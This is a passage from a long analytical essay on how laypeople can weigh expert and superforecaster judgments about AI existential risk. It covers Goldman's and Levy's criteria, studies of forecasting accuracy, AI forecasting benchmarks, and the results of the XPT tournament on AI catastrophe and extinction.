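Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day it was predicted. But nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way.

Many statements in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. The layperson can still see how each expert responds to objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves most unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. In disputes over AI risk, this test works best in writing, where a reader has time to list the objections and check which were answered.

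Counting a claim's supporters is misleading when they are not independent. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A reader who is 50% confident in the claim should become 80% confident on hearing the endorsement. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view separately, the reader's confidence should rise to about 94%. If the second expert endorses whatever the first does, the reader's confidence should stay at 80%.

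In general, if H is the claim and X and Y are the two endorsements, the odds change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The last ratio is 1 whenever the second expert is just as likely to follow the first on a false claim as on a true one, even if they follow the first only 40% of the time. The second endorsement adds evidence only if the second expert might have caught a mistake that the first missed, either by studying the matter separately or by looking hard for faults in the first expert's reasons.

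In 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures show that the worry is not confined to a fringe, but not how many of them had examined the argument rather than trusted a colleague who had. Superforecasters who have read one another's forecasts are not independent either. In Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report, the answers superforecasters gave before any discussion are better evidence of how many separately found the argument weak.

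**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, both sides have interests, so a reader who checks only the side they distrust will find some, whichever side that is. Companies that sell AI have a reason to play down its dangers, while safety researchers depend on funders who take those dangers seriously. Forecasting organisations benefit when governments want forecasts. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and paid for the superforecasters' review of his report.

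### Whether a layperson can apply these criteria

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), argues that using Goldman's criteria in any depth requires the expertise that laypeople lack. A layperson who tries is doing much the same thing as an expert who trespasses on another field.

Levy goes through the criteria one by one. A well-prepared debater will look better than a genuine expert who debates badly. Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if it is independent, but scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether such reliance has gone too far. Both sides of a lasting dispute can usually find people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of people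 who spread doubt about established science. Even track records can be hard to judge. For example, a driver can tell that new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the experts they employ, while someone who trusts bad sources can be just as conscientious and end up trusting bad experts.

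Levy is right about independence and interests. An outside reader cannot tell whether safety researchers agree because they have checked one another's work or because they all belong to the same circle. His argument has less force against a test in which specialists judge and the layperson only reads the verdict. If a critic summarises an argument and one of its defenders accepts the summary, the layperson can see that without understanding the argument or the summary. Levy would point out that the layperson still has to trust the defender, but this takes little trust, because a defender who dislikes the criticism has a motive to find fault with the summary. That motive also makes a refusal weaker evidence than an acceptance.

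Such a test can only rule out critics who don't know what they are attacking. When two experts both understand the argument and still disagree about it, Levy's objection applies in full, and a layperson has no quick way to tell who is right.

### What a job title proves

Credentials are the easiest of Goldman's sources to look up, but a job in AI research does not show that someone knows the arguments about AI risk. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

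A third of the survey's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. More than half (58%) had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways to keep control of systems more capable than people. The academics were slightly less familiar than the whole group with scalable oversight and instrumental convergence. The survey's abstract overstates the lack of familiarity by saying that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when in fact 21% knew it well or fairly well.

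In Field's two clusters of views, people who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

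Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature, and some of his figures fit this. Among participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off our AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Participants also read a short passage, in most cases about the dangers of advanced technology, and their views barely changed. A few pages can't teach someone the subject, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect them to have had some clear effect.

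Recognising a term is also a poor measure of understanding. About half the participants agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term well. People who have come across the idea under another name would fail a vocabulary test, while those who know only the term would pass.

### The restatement test

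A reader can test a critic's knowledge of the subject by checking whether the critic can restate the argument in a way its defenders accept, cites its current version, and can name the strongest reply a defender would make.

Defenders have to judge the restatement because outsiders are bad at judging it, as the marks from 2015 suggest. Asking for the current version catches mistakes like the one Collins made about underground detectors. Naming the strongest reply requires the kind of knowledge he used against Barish. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the groups did something close to the first step when they summarised each other's arguments.

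A critic can now get a fair summary of almost any argument from a language model, so answers to a defender's follow-up questions are better evidence of understanding than a polished paragraph. But a critic who fails the test may still have found a real error. The reader should pass the claimed error to someone who can check it, and give little weight to the critic's overall verdict.

Nuño Sempere, a superforecaster who co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, is uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and has criticised the people who give them. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he argues that selection effects influence which arguments people discover and pass on, that the community worried about AI has problems in how it forms beliefs, and that long chains of reasoning with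 imperfect concepts deserve less confidence.

Sempere restates the argument that an arbitrarily capable AI would be a great danger to humanity, so AI must become dangerous at some level of capability. Many defenders would recognise this, but Carlsmith's argument is different because it concerns a particular kind of system by a particular date. Carlsmith has largely conceded the point about selection effects, saying that his own circle is heavily selected for worry. Sempere also asks which of the older concerns, such as systems that improve themselves or hide their intentions, carry over to deep learning, the method behind current AI. That was the right question in 2023, but anyone using his answer today should ask it again about newer systems.

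The strongest reply is that imperfect concepts make low estimates as doubtful as high ones. The critic's conclusion survives this because he claims only that doom is not close to certain, and he still considers the risk important. His criticism is therefore a good argument against an estimate of 80%, but not against Carlsmith's original 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is a criticism in the other direction. It engages with what forecasters do, discussing the reference classes they have tried and answering Tetlock's defence of the method. The XPT results it discusses were two years old at the time, which is recent enough. It is less clear whether forecasters accept its account. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), writing as a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, complains of "incongruities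 and fictions" in the essay. Hickman summarises the essay's claim carefully, including its exception for purely physical systems, so the complaint deserves attention. A reader should find out which statements Hickman rejects and whether other forecasters reject them too.

Narayanan and Kapoor most need to answer Karger's reply about unstated assumptions. They can't do so by pointing out that AI extinction has no precedent, because officials' private guesses aren't based on precedent either.

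## How generalist forecasters compare with specialists outside AI

A critic who understands an argument may still be bad at predicting what will happen. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise, and outside AI, researchers have scored forecasts by specialists and generalists on politics, epidemics and social trends. The best generalists seem to have an advantage over specialists, but it is much smaller than the figure people usually quote.

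### Expert Political Judgment

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) describes this as a puzzle about what "expert" could mean, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists and checked them against events. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares regional specialists with random guessing, simple statistical rules, undergraduates and people Tetlock called "dilettantes". When forecasting for their own regions, the specialists did little better than random guessing, no better than the dilettantes, and worse than the statistical rules.

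The dilettantes in Tetlock's book were experts with PhDs answering questions outside their precise area, which he doesn't explain until the last appendix. Many people misremember the book as showing that well-read generalists match experts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, did too until they checked it for *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Narrow specialisation added little for people who already had advanced training, but undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Tetlock could not test superforecasters, because nobody had identified any yet.

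Tetlock also found that people who drew on many theories and sources consistently beat those who relied on one big theory. That is a reason to be wary of an economist or an AI researcher who explains everything with a single model.

### The claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year it gave the most accurate 2% the title "superforecasters" and had them work together. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported, based on a leak, that the project's best forecasters had beaten analysts with access to classified information by 30%. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski 2021), a white paper for the project's commercial successor, Good Judgment, repeated the claim.

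The underlying evidence seems to be an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, covering 139 geopolitical questions. The analysts' combined forecasts had an average error score of 0.23, and the project's best combined forecasts scored 0.15, about 35% lower. Leech and Yagudin objected that the two sides had combined their forecasts differently.

The analysts used a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. People who feel sure can trade more, which gives their views more influence on the price. The analysts' market also had little trading, and such markets tend to be less accurate than a carefully weighted average of forecasts.

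The project's 0.15 came from a formula that averaged the latest forecasts from selected volunteers. It gave more weight to volunteers with better records, more expertise and more promising results on psychological tests, then pushed the average towards 0 or 1. This last step helps because averages are often too cautious. If several people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event, they would be more confident if they could see all of it. Suppose the average is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.02, although the individual forecasts are the same. If it doesn't happen, the score gets worse, so the size of the push has to match how overcautious the average is.

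Goldstein and colleagues also picked this formula after the fact from about twenty. They replied that several of the others came within 2% of it, so the choice probably didn't matter much.

The volunteers also had their own prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the analysts' market. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), also by Leech and Yagudin, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

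Even the 10% may have little to do with expertise. The volunteers received gift cards for taking part, and the analysts may have trusted secret information too much. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out in a reply to the review that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered many subjects. An analyst might therefore have been what Tetlock calls a dilettante, forecasting the price of the rouble, for example, despite specialising in the Horn of Africa.

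Warren Hatch replied for Good Judgment that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining them with experts rather than choosing between them. He was right about the research, but the same objection defeats the 30% claim, because the winning formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review, which had said it did. They knew of no other study that compared superforecasters with the analysts' market.

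Karvetski's own data are better, but they include no comparison with specialists. He took 108 questions from 2015 to 2021 and compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 members of the public who had forecast the same question on the same day. The superforecasters' errors were 36% smaller, which is good evidence that they are unusually accurate.

### Infectious disease and COVID-19

Studies of disease forecasting are a fairer test, because the experts answered questions about their own subject. In the study Leech and Yagudin considered the best they found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. A larger project by the forecasting company Hypermind covered 217 questions about infectious disease. According to IFP, experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who were also experienced forecasters did best.

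The experts had all chosen to take part in a forecasting project, so the gap might be wider with ordinary experts. But a 3% advantage is too small to justify overruling an epidemiologist. The success of people with both kinds of experience is more informative, because it suggests that subject knowledge and forecasting practice each help.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths. An anonymous user also gave one of the earliest warnings of the pandemic, when many public health experts were playing down the risk. But specialists did better at predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American intelligence agencies called the risk notable in early December 2021 and later very high, while Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. The agencies had evidence that the public could not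 see. Researchers at AI companies are sometimes in the same position, since they work with models before anyone outside has used them.

Unlike forecasters, most experts have no public scores, so a policymaker's real choice may be between one of the best forecasters and an average expert. But officials often need an explanation more than a number. Knowing the probability that cases will double, for example, is not enough to understand how a virus spreads or how to stop it. The superforecaster Michael Story recalls Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, saying that some of the most useful material in the pandemic was qualitative.

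### Social scientists forecasting their own subjects

In May 2020 the Forecasting Collaborative asked teams of scientists to predict twelve American social trends, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each party and racial bias, month by month for a year (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The 86 teams that entered received 39 months of past data and could choose which trends to forecast. 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the same data.

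On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the public, though they did significantly better on four trends. Their forecasts were also compared with three simple rules: using the historical average, extending a straight line, and starting from the latest value and adding random changes. The scientists beat all three rules on only one trend in the first round, and on five in a second round that November, when they had six more months of data.

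Teams were slightly more accurate if a member had published research on the trend in question or had taken part in earlier forecasting tournaments, but each of these factors accounted for 1% or less of the variation in accuracy. Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

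The scientists were forecasting at a difficult time. Several trends jumped in the first months of the pandemic, and many teams had assumed the trends would stay close to their latest values. No group of superforecasters took part, and they might have done just as badly. Still, the results suggest asking a specialist who predicts a trend whether they have fitted it to data and whether any of their forecasts have been scored.

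### How a track record misleads

If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about eleven will get at least nine right by luck alone. Luck probably played a similar role in the social scientists' tournament, where only one of the first round's top teams was among the winners of the second. Teams updated only about half of the first-round forecasts for the second round, which may explain part of the turnover. Accuracy in the first round was correlated with accuracy in the second on eleven of the twelve trends, but only weakly. Superforecasters were more consistent, staying accurate in later years of their tournament, though working in elite teams probably helped them.

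Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. If every event on a list has a 4% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.038, and a careless one who always says 10% averages 0.042. If every event has a 40% chance, the perfect forecaster averages 0.24. Someone comparing raw scores would therefore prefer a careless forecaster with easy questions to a perfect one with hard questions. Questions also get easier as the outcome approaches. In Karvetski's data, the public's forecasts just before the outcome were about as accurate as superforecasters' forecasts a month earlier. He avoided both problems by comparing forecasts of the same question made on the same day, and readers should check for similar matching before comparing any two scores.

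Even a long record on well-matched questions may not cover the subject or time span in dispute. Karvetski's questions stayed open for 214 days on average, so nobody can tell from them how well a superforecaster judges the next 75 years. IFP notes that in a technical field such as research mathematics, people without training would probably not understand the question. Leech and Yagudin suspected that machine learning might be a subject where expertise helps, and suggested recruiting people from the field who enjoy forecasting, although they gave this only 40% confidence.

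Groups have an advantage over individuals because some of their members' errors cancel out. When Karvetski combined each side's forecasts, the superforecasters' lead over the public fell from 36% to 25%, since the public had more errors to cancel. Comparing the superforecasters' median with one researcher's figures, as when Good Judgment's panel reviewed Carlsmith's report, therefore favours the superforecasters even apart from any difference in skill. The XPT makes a fairer comparison by using the median of a group of experts.

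### What happens when everyone follows the best record

Making everyone's full record public and scoring it correctly might not solve these problems. In *Track Records*, Huang runs a computer simulation and finds that such records can make a community less accurate.

The simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, with six possible answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some with larger random errors than others. Each also predicts the next toss and has a public track record, which is their average Brier score so far. They then consult the colleagues with the best records and mix those colleagues' average opinion with their own. They differ in how many colleagues they consult, from the top 5% to the top half, and in how much weight they give to other people's views.

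For comparison, Huang ran a version in which the scientists ranked one another by track record but ignored one another's opinions. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate than those who listened to nobody. Being widely consulted also became a much weaker sign of being right.

In the early rounds, a good record is mostly luck, so the lucky scientists gain followers and their mistakes spread. Longer records don't correct this, because by then everyone holds similar opinions, and track records can't be used to distinguish people who nearly agree. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who predicts 72% scores worse than someone who predicts 70% by an average of only 0.0004 per toss.

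Huang tries two remedies. When the scientists wait fifty rounds before consulting anyone, accuracy improves greatly. When half of them choose whom to consult at random, opinions stay more varied but some people listen to poor performers, so accuracy improves only a little. Neither remedy is easy to apply in practice, because many fields produce few results to score and no individual has a reason to seek worse advice for the good of the group.

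The simulation models communities whose members learn from one another. A legislator who follows the best forecaster doesn't make the forecasts worse, because the forecasters aren't copying the legislator. The result also depends on people shifting their trust quickly. Huang discusses a model by Bruner and Holman in which people learn slowly whom to consult, and the most reliable people do end up with the most influence. But superforecasters and AI safety researchers are both small groups whose members read one another's work, and a few early successes could easily have shaped what everyone in either group now believes.

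### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of what made superforecasters valuable. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores them on dataset questions, which ask about published series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked above their median on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also indistinguishable from superforecasters.

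Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from July 2024, when the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute extrapolates from those old scores and concedes that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complained that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were unlike those its clients ask, and that AI systems might be copying market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' work, but its point about the old baseline is sound.

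Metaculus runs a contest that collects new forecasts from ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, and compares their combined answers with those of the ten best AI systems, which can't see the Pros' answers. The Pros led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but the gap was only 1.25 points in spring 2026, over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the summer round. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. These recent results don't fit Good Judgment's description of the contest as one that the Pros always won by a large margin.

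Individual Pros still have a slight edge at the top. Nine of the ten beat every AI system in the spring, and four did so in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revised his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. He works with a company that builds such systems, but the standings are public.

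AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions with answers due in weeks or months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the next problem is to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts. An example is how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. Most of Carlsmith's premises are conditional forecasts, and nobody can score a forecast about what follows a trillion-dollar AI accident unless the accident happens.

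Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI safety researchers and their critics can now both get a well-calibrated outside view from software. A generalist who contributes only a sensible base rate is therefore offering something both sides can easily get. The Hypermind result suggests that such a forecast is most useful to someone who also knows the subject.

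AI forecasters can also build a track record much faster than people. ForecastBench gives a new system a preliminary ranking once 225 of its dataset forecasts have known outcomes, which takes about ten days. This reduces the role of luck, but only on questions that resolve within days.

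## How generalist forecasters compare with AI experts on AI

Generalists' forecasting records on elections and epidemics don't show whether they forecast as well on AI. In the XPT, generalists and AI experts answered the same questions about AI in 2022, and by mid-2025 events had settled some of those questions.

### How the XPT worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Williams gives these figures. Hadshar reverses them, which must be a mistake, because the table in the same post includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on threats to humanity in general.

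Karger described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read what other teams had written and could revise its forecasts. Everyone estimated the main risks to humanity and answered a random selection of 45 questions about nearer events.

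The organisers set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful. Since a bonus due in 2100 wouldn't motivate participants, the long-run questions used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what superforecasters and experts will say. Karger and others had tried this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers could be checked. People who predicted superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than people with no incentive. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show the method works for events 80 years away. Participants also earned nothing for their own estimates of the long-run risks, which are the estimates the tournament's report mainly relies on.

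Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five experts. This may not support the low estimates because, as Hadshar points out, superforecasters scored higher by being better at predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, and anyone who holds the common view will score well by assuming that others think much as they do.

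### Who took part, and who left

The organisers recruited experts by writing to laboratories, universities and think tanks and asking their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who qualified. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning it does not represent AI researchers or any other definable group.

The selection could have biased the estimates in either direction. Karger suggests that the most worried researchers may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. But 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat. Three superforecasters who stayed away told Karger that they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and that they would rather do something else. The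 superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, which makes it hard to tell how far the debate changed anyone's mind. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight on the change because news about AI safety at the time could have caused it. He thought some of the exchanges were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing".

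### What the two groups forecast

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe or extinction by each of three dates.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
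| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The relative gap is smaller for later deadlines. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so part of the disagreement is about how soon the danger will come.

The experts' estimates were not higher than the superforecasters' for every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can estimate that risk from the geological record, and the groups disagreed about risks that have no such record. Superforecasters still thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe.

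Both groups expected this century to bring an advanced AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other trials. The experts' median date was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about AI's effects. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that had changed the world as profoundly. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap between them narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold. (The starting figures differ from those in the table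 because fewer people answered.) Similarly, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report found his premises about the technology likelier than he did, but his premises about society's collapse much less likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives another reason to doubt how carefully the superforecasters had checked that their forecasts fit together. In the later survey, they gave a 3.75% chance that AI would produce growth above 15% in a year by 2070. The institute also put their forecasts of computing prices, spending and efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing needed for AI that transforms the economy, and got about 35%. If the superforecasters accepted the model, they should have given a figure about nine times as high, though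 they may have had good reasons to reject it. The model also depends on Cotra's assumptions about how much computing such AI needs.

Some good generalist forecasters also disagree with those in the XPT. According to a comment on the same summary, 13 members of Samotsvety, the group Sempere co-founded, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25% if no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so this figure is not directly comparable with 2.13%. But the difference in wording can hardly explain a twelvefold gap, so someone who decides to trust forecasters with good records still has to choose among them.

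Karger also warns that researchers don't know how to elicit very small probabilities. In a survey of the public run alongside the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave chances of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but even a small fraction of that difference would exceed the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

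### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The typical member of the public did far worse, about as well as someone in the bottom 3% of tournament participants.

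Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the difference between the best and worst groups, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

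Superforecasters and domain experts both expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. In each field, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, where superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, where superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and climate experts 0.60 million. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from specialists' usual optimism about their own field, which happened to be warranted in AI.

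### How much the AI results favour the experts

Four of the settled questions were about what AI systems could do. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

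| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the experts or the superforecasters have the better picture of AI progress. Each ratio shows how far one result should shift the odds towards the experts. If the four results are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios:

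2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The odds become 65 to 1, and the reader should be over 98% confident in the experts' picture.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each result would still have surprised someone who already knew the others. That is doubtful here, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. If that one misjudgment explains everything, the four results count as one piece of evidence with a typical ratio of about 3 to 1, and the reader should be about 75% confident. One could also treat the three benchmarks as one surprise and the Olympiad as another, since the medal came later and required long proofs. That gives about 10 to 1. The evidence favours the experts on any of these assumptions, but its strength depends on how related the questions were, which can't be determined from the scores.

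The ratio also compares only these two groups, and the experts were wrong about AI progress too, though less so than the generalists. Someone who had given each of the four results a 60% chance would beat the experts by 65 to 1, again assuming the results are independent.

None of these ratios applies to extinction, because they are evidence about who forecasts benchmarks better, not about whether AI will kill everyone. The superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance. Multiplying those odds by 65 would raise the chance to 20%, far above the experts' own 3%. The benchmark results should change the estimate of extinction only if they were more likely to occur if the people worried about extinction are right than if the unworried are.

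The XPT suggests that the benchmark results were about equally likely whether the participants more worried about AI risk or those less worried are right. Karger and colleagues compared the most worried third of participants with the least worried third and found that their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. If both groups expected similar benchmark scores, the actual scores favour neither. This is consistent with the lack of correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-run risk. The benchmark results are still evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and a reader who had relied on the superforecasters for that should now expect it sooner.

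The worried participants made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. They may be right, but someone who thinks that only much more capable systems will be dangerous would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. We therefore can't tell from this pattern whether the forecasts reflect bias or a coherent belief about when the danger starts.

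### Forecasts by people close to the field

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed another set of forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 about AI results that year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. As a group, they were much more worried than the XPT's experts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of this having extremely bad results, such as extinction, above 10%.

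The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the level of human experts, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were 7 points too high on one software test and about 13 too low on a test of computer use. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Some had thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest their models were dangerous.

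The forecasters did worse at predicting developments outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks many forecasters failed to foresee how much a model could help someone with only basic training in biology.

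According to Epoch AI, a study from earlier in 2025 found that superforecasters and biology experts had also drastically underestimated how much help AI could give with biological threats. Such forecasts depend on knowledge of both biology and AI, and the biologists' expertise in biology alone did not prevent this error.

These people were more accurate in forecasting benchmarks, but that doesn't show they are better forecasters, because they forecast only about a year ahead, while XPT participants forecast the Olympiad result almost three years ahead. A comparison within the group is more useful. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were no more accurate and, if anything, did slightly worse. As in the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose view of the long run was right.

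### How the superforecasters' views have changed

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the two groups mostly agreed in LEAP's first three surveys, and that where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Sometimes the superforecasters expected more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), they predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2040, while experts predicted 25%.

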